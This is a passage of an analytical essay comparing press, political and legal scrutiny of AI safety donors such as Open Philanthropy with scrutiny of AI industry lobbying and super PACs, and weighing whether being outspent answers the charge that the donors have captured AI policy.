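
Defenders of the safety donors often say that the press treats industry lobbying as routine and philanthropy as suspect. They seem partly right about tone. Companies must file lobbying figures every quarter, so industry lobbying gets regular and often neutral coverage. Reporters more often question whether the safety donors' spending is legitimate. But watchdog groups and some news outlets are just as hostile to the industry's money, and the law currently does little to expose either side's political spending.

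### Politico's coverage

The complaint that safety philanthropy is examined more closely than corporate lobbying began with readers of Politico. The Technoskeptic, which estimated that industry outspends safety groups 200 to one, accused technology reporters of "access journalism", meaning that they favour the companies their outlets depend on. Others objected that Politico presented corporate lobbying as normal and philanthropy as sinister.

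Brendan Bordelon, who wrote Politico's 2023 article on Open Philanthropy's fellows, in fact covered both sides at around the same time.

| Published | Whose influence | What Bordelon reported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Industry | Software lobbyists were helping to shape California's main AI bill |
| October 2023 | Safety donors | Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies |
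| Early December 2023 | Industry | Five AI companies were helping to pay for six Senate fellows |
| Mid-December 2023 | Safety donors | RAND had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI |
| February 2024 | Safety donors | Two nonprofits had hired their first lobbyists |
| Spring 2024 | Industry | IBM, Meta and their allies had persuaded key lawmakers to worry less about advanced AI |

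These six stories rule out the simplest version of the complaint, that Politico ignored the industry. They don't prove that its coverage was balanced, because Politico published other stories on the subject.

Bordelon also raised similar objections to both sides. The October article described a "powerful influence network" behind Open Philanthropy's fellows, and the spring article described a "new influence web" led by IBM and Meta. In early December, Bordelon wrote that the new Senate fellowship was covered in "AI industry fingerprints". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight had criticised Open Philanthropy's fellows in October, and he criticised the Senate fellows too. He said most people would worry if large banks paid for staff who worked on the Banking Committee.

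The choice of words gives the complaint more support. In September, Bordelon (2023) described technology lobbyists as "hedging their bets" by working in state capitals as well as in Washington. The February article was headlined *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* and opened by reporting that critics saw the lobbying as a "well-funded smokescreen" to prevent regulation and competition. The two nonprofits had each spent close to $100,000 in a quarter, while Meta spent an average of $4.8 million a quarter that year.

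Some of the disagreement is about which money to look at. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, one source called the money for AI fellows and congressional staff "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of groups linked to effective altruism. The Technoskeptic says lobbying money is lopsided the other way. Both could be right. A reporter who investigates fellowships will naturally write more about safety donors.

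Fortune (2023) made the story sound worse by summarising the October article as saying that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". That was unfair to an organisation that published most of its grants, but partly understandable, since someone who met a fellow in a Senate office might not have known who was paying the fellow's salary.

### The attacks on safety donors

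Later criticism came from people in or close to government. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) traces the charge to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. Weiss-Blatt calculated that Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

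The $1 billion is plausible as a running total, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million to AI in 2024 and 2025. Sacks called it "propaganda money", but much of what safety donors give pays for technical research. He also cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is almost no evidence of the effect of American donors.

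Matthew Adelstein, a student sympathetic to effective altruism who writes about it, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, not the extinction risks that the donors emphasise. If that is right, the donors can't have created most of the distrust. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

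The attacks became much more intense in September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Sacks, by then a former AI czar but still an adviser, repeated his earlier charge. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to force the military into submission.

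These officials attacked the safety movement's beliefs more than its funding. Their main objection, that slowing AI down would help China, was about policy and would apply even if the movement had no money. Forlini suggests that opponents of regulation were using culture-war language to discredit a wider public anxiety about AI.

The press coverage was more about money:

- On Fox News, Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, presented Moskovitz as a Democratic megadonor and reported Coefficient Giving's $1 billion plan for AI.
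- Two days later the Washington Examiner published Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.
- The conservative site Hot Air followed with Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*.
- At the end of the month, Carroll (2026), in *Effective altruism*, called the movement an atheist religion of the global tech elite.

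Criticism also came from outside the administration and from the left. A month earlier, Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) had warned that Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy would soon become very powerful as employees of AI companies gave away their new wealth. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic in October, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) attacked the movement from the left as an excuse for the rich to hoard their wealth.

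The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that anti-AI sentiment appeared to have grown since the attacks began. A poll can't show whether the attacks backfired or had no effect.

Some reporting on safety money has been more careful. The Washington Examiner based its story about Georgetown staff in the Biden White House on documents, and printed a reply from Benjamin Buchanan, the AI adviser at its centre. He said he had complied with every ethics rule and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The article also said that in 2025 Moskovitz had moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. In 2023, Politico had listed that investment among the donors'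 ties to AI companies, so scrutiny may have influenced his decision.

### The attacks on industry money

Industry's political spending also has regular critics. Public Citizen counts the lobbyists who work on AI, and Issue One adds up what technology companies spend on lobbying. Like Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion, their figures can sound larger than they are. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* reports that clients hired 3,410 lobbyists on AI in 2023, up 120% from the year before. But that total counts a lobbyist once for each client, and there were 2,136 individual lobbyists.

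These groups rarely treat the spending as routine. Public Citizen has called Leading the Future and similar committees "corporate supremacist" super PACs, as Sledge reported in The Intercept. In its September 2026 report, Campaign Legal Center accused President Trump of turning donations to his inauguration into an "open invitation for corporate bribery" and concluded that corporations tend to get the policies they paid for. The report is at least as harsh as anything Politico wrote about Open Philanthropy, and its conclusion about the power of money is stronger than the research on lobbying supports.

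Several news outlets have been equally suspicious. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) reports that a little-known nonprofit, the Innovative Future Collective, took senior aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, where they visited companies such as Meta, Amazon and Palantir. The group includes lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. Andrabi's *AI Is the New AIPAC* (2026), in The Nation, called election spending by AI companies, including Anthropic, deceptive and destructive. Koltai examined the AI super PACs' advertising for Bellingcat, which specialises in investigations using public data.

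The Intercept's analysis of election filings was among the most detailed, though the publication has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. It disclosed the lawsuit to its readers, and anyone can check its figures against the filings.

Mild coverage is also easy to find. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* has a headline that favors the lobbyists, although the article reports that lawmakers and lobbyists credited the campaign with helping to prevent regulation. Axios' *AI+ Government* matter-of-factly listed the firms that Anthropic and OpenAI had hired and compared the two companies' spending with that of larger companies. But stories about lobbying totals can also include sharp criticism. Quartz reported that technology companies had spent $50 million in nine months and quoted Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican,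 accusing them of trying to "flood the zone".

An article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, makes the best argument that the press has been too kind to industry. It points out that outlets covered private meetings between legislators and the heads of AI companies in 2023 as a sign of how seriously Congress was taking AI. One local broadcaster called the companies "industry experts" helping policymakers find a way forward. A reporter could have described the same meetings as an influence campaign, as Bordelon did with the fellowships. But a critic picked these examples to make a point, and someone with the opposite view could pick coverage from Sludge and The Nation.

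### Who can be forced to answer?

Official investigations can force AI companies to hand over records, which news stories and speeches can't do, but many of these investigations have nothing to do with political spending. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, began investigating OpenAI in 2023 over possible harm to consumers. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to provide information about investments in AI developers. These inquiries show that the government examines AI companies, but they shouldn't count as scrutiny of lobbying, donations or grants.

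The main legal challenge to the industry's election money is a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) about American Mission and Think Big, the Republican and Democratic arms of Leading the Future. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) announced the complaint in May. Each super PAC reported paying nearly all of its money to a different new Delaware company for advertising and many other services. The two companies were formed on the same day, and both gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

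| Super PAC | Company it paid | Share of its spending | At the time of the complaint | By late October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Lantern Production Consultants | 96.8% | over $6.4 million | $21.3 million |
| American Mission | Summit Ridge Media Group | 94.4% | over $4.1 million | $17.4 million |

The earlier figures come from Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, and the later ones from The Intercept's analysis, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The complaint was therefore about roughly $10.5 million. The often-quoted figure of more than $30 million is what the network had paid the two companies by the autumn.

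Campaign Legal Center alleges in its complaint that both super PACs hid their consultants and advertisers by paying them through companies that exist only on paper. It suggests that some of these vendors may have wanted to hide that they worked for opponents of AI regulation, or for a network that supports both parties. Both super PACs named their donors. Leading the Future says its methods are legal, and nobody has yet shown otherwise. Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against a super PAC active in Democratic primaries and a Republican candidate in Texas, so it wasn't singling out AI.

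The FEC couldn't act on any of them. It needs a quorum of four members to make major decisions, and the FEC (2026) told a court in April that it had lacked one since May 1, 2025. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reports that the commission could not investigate, issue fines or complete formal audits. NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026) reports that it had only two members in the spring and 195 enforcement cases waiting. It still lacked a quorum in late October. The FEC couldn't have acted on a complaint against Public First either, so the lack of a quorum protected both networks.

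The safety side has faced a different kind of legal pressure. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. One was Encode, which had supported California's SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, for information about its funders.

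OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the request to Encode, saying that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding it. Encode denied that Musk was funding it. It is fair for OpenAI to ask whether its opponent in court is paying a supposedly independent group, but that doesn't explain why it would need messages about a state bill.

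A subpoena has legal force, although the recipient can ask a judge to narrow it or throw it out. These subpoenas are therefore more coercive than any of the press coverage, especially for groups with only a few staff. A nonprofit that isn't in a lawsuit with OpenAI can't use a subpoena to find out which think tanks and advocacy groups the company funds.

Members of Congress have also asked about safety money. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND about its part in Biden's executive order. He asked which RAND staff had worked on the order and which had received pay from another organisation since January 2021. He gave RAND two weeks to reply. Cruz was in the minority and his letter was a request, so RAND was free to refuse.

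Cruz's letter shows how press scrutiny can lead to political scrutiny. It cites Bordelon's reporting several times, including his finding that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, though RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz then tied the order to a supposed plan to censor Americans, which Politico had not alleged. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, when most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

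### How to count the coverage

All of these examples show what coverage can look like, but they can't show which side gets more of it. A systematic count could.

The count should cover January 2023 to December 2026 and use outlets chosen in advance, such as Politico, Axios, Bloomberg Government, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Fox News, the Washington Examiner, The Intercept and The Nation. The search terms should pair "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with "lobbying", "super PAC", "think tank", "fellowship" or "donor". Including "effective altruism" would distort the count, because critics often use the term for safety money and there is no equivalent single label for industry money.

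Readers would then sort the articles by whose money was the main subject. Anthropic would need its own category, because Strom and Crozier connect it to effective altruism and the safety groups, while Andrabi and Campaign Legal Center count it as industry. Without that category, hostile stories about Anthropic could count toward either side's total.

Judging tone is harder. Researchers could replace every name with "Organisation A" or "Organisation B" and ask at least two people to record separately whether each article alleges a hidden motive, quotes a critic, and includes a reply. If the raters often disagreed, their ratings would be unreliable.

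A comparison of articles per dollar would depend on which spending channel is counted. Companies spent between 12 and 57 times as much as safety groups on federal lobbying in 2025, so by this standard they should have received 12 to 57 times as many articles. In the 2026 elections the two sides spent similar amounts and should have received similar coverage. The comparison can't be made for think tank funding because there is no usable industry total.

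News coverage isn't proportional to spending. Politico published one article about two nonprofits that had spent about $200,000 between them. At that rate, Meta's lobbying in an average quarter of 2023 would have called for 24 articles, more than readers would want.

Comparing similar events would be more informative. OpenAI was also new to federal lobbying in 2023, so a researcher could compare coverage of its first lobbyists with that of the two nonprofits' first lobbyists. The researcher could also compare coverage of the AAAS and Horizon fellowships, and of the launches of Leading the Future and Public First. If reporters were consistently more suspicious of the safety side in such pairs, differences in the size or type of spending could not easily explain it.

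### Bias or news value?

Even a clear difference in coverage could come from something other than bias, such as novelty. Companies have lobbied Congress for generations, while a network of donors worried about human extinction was new to most readers in 2023. If novelty matters, new forms of industry influence should attract suspicion too, and they did. Bordelon investigated the AAAS programme for AI fellows within about two months of its start, and Leading the Future has had critical coverage for much of its short life.

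Safety donors are also easier to investigate. A reporter can reconstruct much of their network from published grant lists, while companies' gifts to think tanks usually leave no public record. Disclosure makes industry spending easier to cover too. Sludge could report on the staff trips because Congress requires aides to disclose them. Safety donors may therefore get some of the extra attention because they disclose more. That is a good reason to require more disclosure from companies, but the published grants are still relevant.

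Paying for people who work inside government is more serious than it may look from the sums involved, and it would surprise many readers, but it is less unusual than the October 2023 article made it seem. Bordelon's own December article mentions hundreds of fellows across the government with outside funding, including more than 270 that AAAS placed that year. Most of the money for the main AAAS programme comes from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. The Horizon fellowships stood out because most of their known funding came from one donor with strong views on a subject the fellows worked on, and an unbiased reporter could have considered that newsworthy.

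These explanations account fairly well for Politico's choice of subjects, but less well for words like "doomsayers" or the mild coverage of company executives' private meetings with legislators. Access journalism could explain some of that, but it fits badly with Bordelon's articles criticising Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. The simplest explanation is that reporters are suspicious of unfamiliar influence and have got used to the familiar kind. This is still a bias that helps companies, but it could arise without anyone trying to protect them.

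The political attacks of 2026 were different. Trump's officials wanted fast AI development and light regulation, and they attacked effective altruism in the same week they rejected calls to slow down. They very likely would not have objected to an equally large foundation that funded campaigns against regulation.

### Would bias make the charge false?

If the count showed that reporters were much harder on safety donors than on companies, the donors could fairly complain of unequal treatment. But that would not change the fact that Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of Horizon fellows who worked in Senate offices, or make the arrangement less open to criticism.

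Bias changes how much weight to give some kinds of evidence. If reporters look harder at one side, they will find more problems there even when both sides behave the same way. The number of critical articles is then a poor guide to which side has done more wrong, and a lack of stories about a company's gifts doesn't show that the gifts are harmless. Loaded descriptions and anonymous critics should count for less when they come from a source known to be hostile, but records of salaries and grants don't depend on the reporter's attitude.

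Cruz's letter is a good example. Cruz was a political opponent of the administration, he got a basic fact about Open Philanthropy wrong, and his claims about censorship had little to do with AI donors. But he also asked who was paying the RAND staff who had worked on a federal order, which is a reasonable question whoever asks it.

The same applies when the target is industry. The Intercept is suing OpenAI, and Campaign Legal Center wants much stricter limits on political money. Neither fact helps explain why two super PACs sent more than 90% of their spending to companies with no known history.

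Unequal scrutiny supports a complaint about the press and a demand for equal treatment. Reporters could treat both sides equally by ignoring the safety donors' grants, or by examining the industry's gifts, trips and consultants as closely as Bordelon examined Horizon. Only the second would help anyone judge whether either side has captured AI policy.

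## Does being outspent answer the charge of capture?

People who answer the charge of capture with spending totals rarely write out their argument. In full, it goes something like this:

1. A group has captured AI policy only if it has more influence over that policy than its opponents have.
2. The side that spends more has more influence.
3. AI companies spend more than safety donors.
4. Therefore, safety donors haven't captured AI policy.

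The conclusion follows from the premises, but all three have problems. The second is doubtful, because Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side with the larger lobbying budget won only about half the time. The third is true of federal lobbying but was probably false of the 2026 elections.

The first premise is the weakest, because a group can capture just part of a policy. A donor could have too much influence over what one Senate office thinks about AI licensing while Nvidia has too much influence over chip exports. The premise also depends on the two sides being opponents whose money cancels out, but sometimes a company and a donor want the same rule, and their money supports the same side.

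A more modest version of the reply is reasonable. A group whose rivals spend far more is less likely to dominate policy than a group with no such rivals. But this is a much better answer to some complaints about the donors than to others.

### Too much influence

The argument that safety groups are outspent works best against the complaint that their donors have too much influence. Companies spent at least 12 times as much as safety groups on federal lobbying in 2025. The laws that safety groups wanted have also mostly failed or passed in a weaker form, and one would expect a better record if the donors were in control. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Governor Hochul got lawmakers to soften the RAISE Act before she signed it, and Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI developers.

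Whether being outspent answers the charge depends largely on who the donors are compared with. Deborah Raji was comparing their network with civil rights and consumer groups, so Google's budget is irrelevant to her argument.

A stronger defence, the argument from countervailing power, is that the donors improve policy by giving industry an organised opponent. Dickinson notes that companies have far more reason than individual voters to organise around a law about their industry. Somebody else has to pay the researchers and lobbyists who put the other case, and philanthropists are among the few who can. Haeder and Yackee's study of federal rules gives this some support. It found that rules under White House review were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied.

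This argument works even if the donors are wrong about AI. Each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes, and officials who hear from both can catch errors they would otherwise miss.

The argument also affects which remedies would be fair. If Congress banned only foundation-funded fellowships, companies would keep their hundreds of lobbyists, and congressional offices would have one fewer alternative to asking companies for help, as Travis Moore of TechCongress once had to.

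But countervailing power justifies having an opposition, not every method the opposition uses. A trial is fairer when both sides have lawyers. If one side also paid the judge's clerk, the other side's larger legal bill wouldn't make that acceptable. The comparison exaggerates a Senate fellow's power, because permanent staff supervise the fellow and the senator makes the decisions, but the point about method still holds. (It holds equally for the Senate fellows whom Microsoft and OpenAI helped to pay for.)

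Almost anyone in politics can also claim to be balancing the other side's power. In *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz writes that advocacy groups funded by "large philanthropic networks" and established corporations use fear to shape legislation, and he says this is why his firm built its own political programme. Jacob Eliosoff, who gave to the safety side, said he was responding to Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz backs.

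The argument therefore has no obvious stopping point. Once two rich networks have matched each other's spending, groups that can't afford to compete may find it harder to be heard than before. Those could include the civil rights and consumer groups Raji had in mind.

### Crowding out other harms

Spending totals are only weakly relevant to Suresh Venkatasubramanian's worry that talk of extinction would draw attention away from the harms of existing systems. Industry's spending would ease this worry if companies used it to keep those harms on the agenda, but they have little reason to. Their lobbying may even make the problem worse by taking up more of legislators' time.

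It would be more useful to compare safety donors' grants with the budgets of groups that work on the harms of existing systems. There doesn't seem to be a published total for those budgets, and even a total would only show which groups had the money to seek attention, without showing which groups received it.

The donors' sincerity doesn't do much to answer the charge either. Someone who honestly overestimates a risk can misdirect policy just as badly as someone who exaggerates it for money. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who studies philanthropy, said in a public discussion in July 2026 that when donors bet on events 300 years away, much of the reasoning is guesswork, whatever evidence they cite (*What should we do about all this AI money?*, Asterisk). This criticism is weaker against donors who expect dangerous AI within years or decades, but they too rely on forecasts that nobody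 can check yet.

The donors' better answer is that attention may not be as scarce as Venkatasubramanian feared. In the 2025 fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, safety groups were on the same side as children's advocates and the music industry, so the donors' money may have helped people whom critics expected it to push aside. But opposing a bill together is fairly easy, and the same groups could become rivals if Congress writes a federal AI law and has to choose which harms to cover.

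### A hidden interest

The size of industry's budget is almost irrelevant to the complaint that donors stand to gain from the policies they support, because even a small investor can have a conflict of interest. Citing the ratio of industry to donor spending is also circular, because calculating it requires assuming that the donors' money isn't industry money.

The donors can say instead that they differ from companies in kind. A company that lobbies for or against a rule usually expects to make money from it, and its executives have to consider shareholders, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna are giving their money away. Tuna told Stanford PACS that there are "extremely strong commercial incentives" to make AI more capable and no comparable incentives to deploy it safely. If she is right, companies seeking profit will push policy in a fairly predictable direction, and philanthropists can push back.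 A donor with no money at stake can also admit a mistake more easily than a company can.

This difference is real but smaller than it sounds. Moskovitz has moved his Anthropic stake to his charity, so a rise in the company's value no longer makes him richer, but it does give the charity more money to spend and therefore more influence. Future donors may have a more ordinary conflict of interest, since Anthropic employees could keep some of their shares while funding work on the rules that Anthropic will have to follow.

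People who run foundations also want things other than money. Democracy Journal's *Democracy and the Donor Class* describes philanthropy as "quite capable of acting like agribusiness, oil, banks" when it thinks its interests are in danger. Grantmakers may care about their reputations, the survival of the groups they fund, and having been right about AI. These interests could lead a foundation to keep defending a policy after new evidence counts against it.

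### Bootleggers and Baptists

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, thinks the donors' good intentions make little practical difference. He borrowed his argument from the economist Bruce Yandle. In his 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recalls reviewing proposed regulations for a federal council in the 1970s. He had expected companies to oppose costly rules, but some were afraid he would get rid of them.

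Yandle explained this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they disapproved of drinking, so the public saw a moral cause. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they made money when their legal competitors closed for the day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999), he calls this a "perhaps novel but crude" theory, though by then other scholars had applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and the NAFTA trade agreement.

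In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe "Baptists". His "bootleggers" are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected their companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and his example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted it to rein in the largest banks, but those banks are now much larger. He argues that the bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right about the danger.

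Andreessen's argument is a serious challenge to the reply based on spending, because the Baptists don't need much money. They supply the moral case, while the bootleggers have the commercial interest and can pay for the lobbying. If he is right, we should expect safety groups to have small budgets and companies to have large ones, so the fact that companies spend more would not answer the charge of capture.

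The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory applies only if the companies want the rules, and most of them have opposed the important ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing powerful models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023, shortly before Andreessen's essay. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed SB 1047 the next year, and OpenAI's president has since helped fund Leading the Future.

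Dean Ball, a policy researcher, makes a broader point that also counts against Andreessen's theory. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) writes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" (rules that keep out competitors) in recent decades. He still thinks regulation can be captured. He expects that schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies would press a central AI regulator to slow the technology down to protect their own businesses. He also accepts that large technology firms have turned existing rules to their advantage, and that capture can come from ordinary contact between officials and companies, without corruption.

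Dickinson's account of California's 2018 privacy law shows how companies can gain from rules they didn't ask for. A wealthy property developer was funding a ballot measure on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own law to head it off. The technology companies got the law's toughest provisions weakened rather than trying to block it, and the large companies could afford to comply more easily than smaller ones. Dickinson doesn't think anyone acted in bad faith.

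That case should worry safety donors more than Andreessen's version does. Someone from outside the industry paid to put a problem on the agenda, and the industry then had a lot of influence over the solution. Although Ball's claim about the past is true, something similar could still happen with AI if Congress decides it must pass a law and asks the leading developers how to write it.

Anthropic is the clearest exception to Ball's claim. It has paid for advocacy for strict rules that smaller developers might struggle to meet, though most of that spending came after Ball wrote. It could be acting from conviction, self-interest or both, and its spending would look the same in each case.

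Andreessen also suspects many of the Baptists, writing that people who draw a salary or grants for spreading alarm about AI are probably bootleggers themselves. He has a point, since a researcher whose job depends on AI being dangerous has a reason to keep finding danger. But many of these researchers probably took the job because they were already worried. And people whose job is to play down the danger, including the lobbyists at Andreessen's firm, have the opposite incentive. As an investor, Andreessen probably has far more to gain from light regulation than a think-tank analyst has from a grant. He concedes that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer, but he soon goes back to their motives.

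### Who voted for the donors?

Industry's spending does least to answer the complaint that philanthropy is unaccountable. In *Just Giving*, Reich argues that large-scale philanthropy turns private assets into public influence, and that this power is largely unaccountable, often perpetual and "lavishly tax-advantaged". Voters can remove a senator and customers can leave a company, but neither can remove a foundation. In a 2013 Boston Review essay, Reich quotes the judge Richard Posner, who called a perpetual foundation "answerable to nobody".

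Tuna accepts part of this description. She told Stanford PACS that governments have to justify themselves to voters and businesses to shareholders, while philanthropy "faces fewer of these constraints". She sees this as an advantage, because donors can support unproven research that might take decades to work.

Reich illustrates his complaint about tax in an article for Stanford Social Innovation Review. A donor in the top US tax bracket who gave $1,000 to charity in 2017 gave up only $610, because the government collected $390 less in tax. Taxpayers who disagree with a donor about AI may therefore help pay for the donor's favourite think tank. This objection applies better to research and training grants than to campaign money, because gifts to super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups aren't deductible as charity. It also applies to companies' gifts to charities.

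Reich is worried about a foundation's absolute size, so showing that industry spends more doesn't answer him. He writes that a larger foundation has more potential power, and that this conflicts with the democratic idea that citizens should have an equal opportunity for political influence. Coefficient Giving could be much smaller than Meta and still give Moskovitz and Tuna far more say over AI policy than nearly all other citizens have.

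Reich and Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, have been arguing about this for about 15 years. They took it up again in the July 2026 discussion hosted by Asterisk, a magazine partly funded by Coefficient Giving. Berger said he sees large-scale philanthropy as a continuation of ordinary personal giving, in which people act on their own idea of a good world. He found Reich's view of the public sphere "almost imperial", as though every private act needed a public justification.

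Reich agreed that people give to express their moral convictions, but asked why that should entitle them to tax subsidies, legal protection and so little accountability. He imagined Bill Gates exercising while watching a documentary about a foreign school curriculum, then deciding to try the curriculum in the United States. Reich said he too has ideas about education when he exercises, "but I do not have the same wallet".

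Berger's best examples were of people whom American elections leave out. A malaria vaccine mostly helps people who can't vote in the United States, and new housing helps people who haven't moved to the area yet. This argument partly applies to AI, because a catastrophe would also harm foreigners and future generations. But it would harm American voters too, who can already ask Congress to protect them.

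On AI policy, Reich seems to have the better case. Paying for advice on federal legislation is a much more direct use of power than paying for a malaria vaccine, which is much like ordinary charity on a larger scale. Reich said that the danger to democracy grows the more a philanthropist tries to change public policy.

Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations. He thinks they can pay for risky, long-term experiments that companies and elected officials avoid, then offer the results to a government that is free to reject them. He describes this as philanthropy auditioning for democratic approval. For example, Andrew Carnegie's grants helped create more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917, and local governments later took over the cost.

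Some of Coefficient Giving's AI work fits that description well. For example, it paid for tests of AI agents, and governments could examine those tests before deciding whether to use them. Its fellowships in Senate offices fit less well, because they help to staff the institution that is supposed to judge donors' projects. Reich didn't discuss the fellowships, but he did advise newly rich AI donors to consider giving through Coefficient Giving, partly because it has the expert staff that they lack.

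Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich from someone working inside a foundation, disputes his idea of accountability. It defines accountability as vulnerability to other people's opinions and potential control. By that definition foundations have plenty, because bad publicity can damage them, the tax authorities oversee them, and Congress can change the law. If press criticism did influence Moskovitz's decision about his Anthropic stake, that would be an example. The reply also argues that the real problem is wealth. A rich person who spends on politics without a foundation has to disclose less and doesn't face a foundation's limits on lobbying.

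Philanthropy Roundtable's *Plutocrats or Pluralists?* criticizes the book more bluntly, calling many of its claims about donors' power "asserted but unsupported". Asking for evidence of what the money achieves is right, but Reich's objection to unequal political power doesn't require proof that a particular foundation changed a particular law.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) parodies the argument by applying it to scholarly books, including Reich's own. Nobody elects their authors, and the books can influence people for centuries. The parody fairly shows that a lack of elections can't be enough to condemn philanthropy, since a free society has many valuable things that nobody voted for. But an author can't use a book to pay the salary of a senator's adviser. The objection is strongest when people whom voters can't remove also have direct access to public decisions, and company lobbyists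 are often in that position too.

### What happens when the donors aren't small?

The defence that safety donors are small gets weaker as their spending grows. Coefficient Giving's AI funding has grown several-fold since 2023. If its conduct was acceptable then only because companies spent so much more, the same conduct is less acceptable now that its budget is larger. Donors who think their conduct is acceptable for some other reason should give that reason instead.

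The growth may be just beginning. In the Asterisk discussion, Reich warned that the estimate of about $40 billion a year in new giving could be far too high, because wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year, not the 10% used in the estimate. He also thought the figure could be too low, since donors have a reason to spend quickly if they expect AI to transform the world soon.

Even at Reich's lower rate, the new money would total about $4 billion a year. Berger expects well under half of it to follow the advice of organisations like his, but less than 3% of the total would be enough to match what large technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

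The safety side probably spent more than industry on the 2026 midterms. People who reply that the smaller spender can't have captured anything would therefore have to say that industry's election money is nothing to worry about, and few of them would accept that.

Critics who relied on the size of the safety donors' budgets have the same problem. David Sacks treated an estimate of more than $1 billion from safety donors as alarming, but the Tech Oversight Project puts industry lobbying since 2020 at $1.3 billion. If the first figure is alarming because of its size, the second is too, though neither is limited to AI policy.

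Criticism of a particular practice doesn't depend on how much each side spends, but critics have to apply it to both sides. Tim Stretton did this when he objected to both sides' congressional fellows. Likewise, someone who dislikes secret donors should object to secrecy at both Public First Action and Build American AI.

Companies' larger budgets give investigators a good reason to look at the companies first, but they don't excuse anything the donors have done. An official who hides a small gift isn't excused because a colleague hid a bigger one.

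### Questions for both sides

It would be fairer to ask the same questions of everyone who pays to influence AI policy, whatever they spend.

| Question | Safety donors | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see who paid, how much and for what? | Good Ventures lists its grants. Donor-advised funds hide who gave much of Horizon's money, and most of Public First Action's donors are unknown. | Companies report their total lobbying. Most of their direct gifts to think tanks leave no public record, and Build American AI needn't name its donors. |
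| Does anyone involved stand to gain, and do they say so? | Moskovitz gave up his personal stake in Anthropic. Other donors may keep shares in AI companies. | The interest is obvious when a company lobbies under its own name, but not when it works through a nonprofit or an academic with undisclosed ties. |
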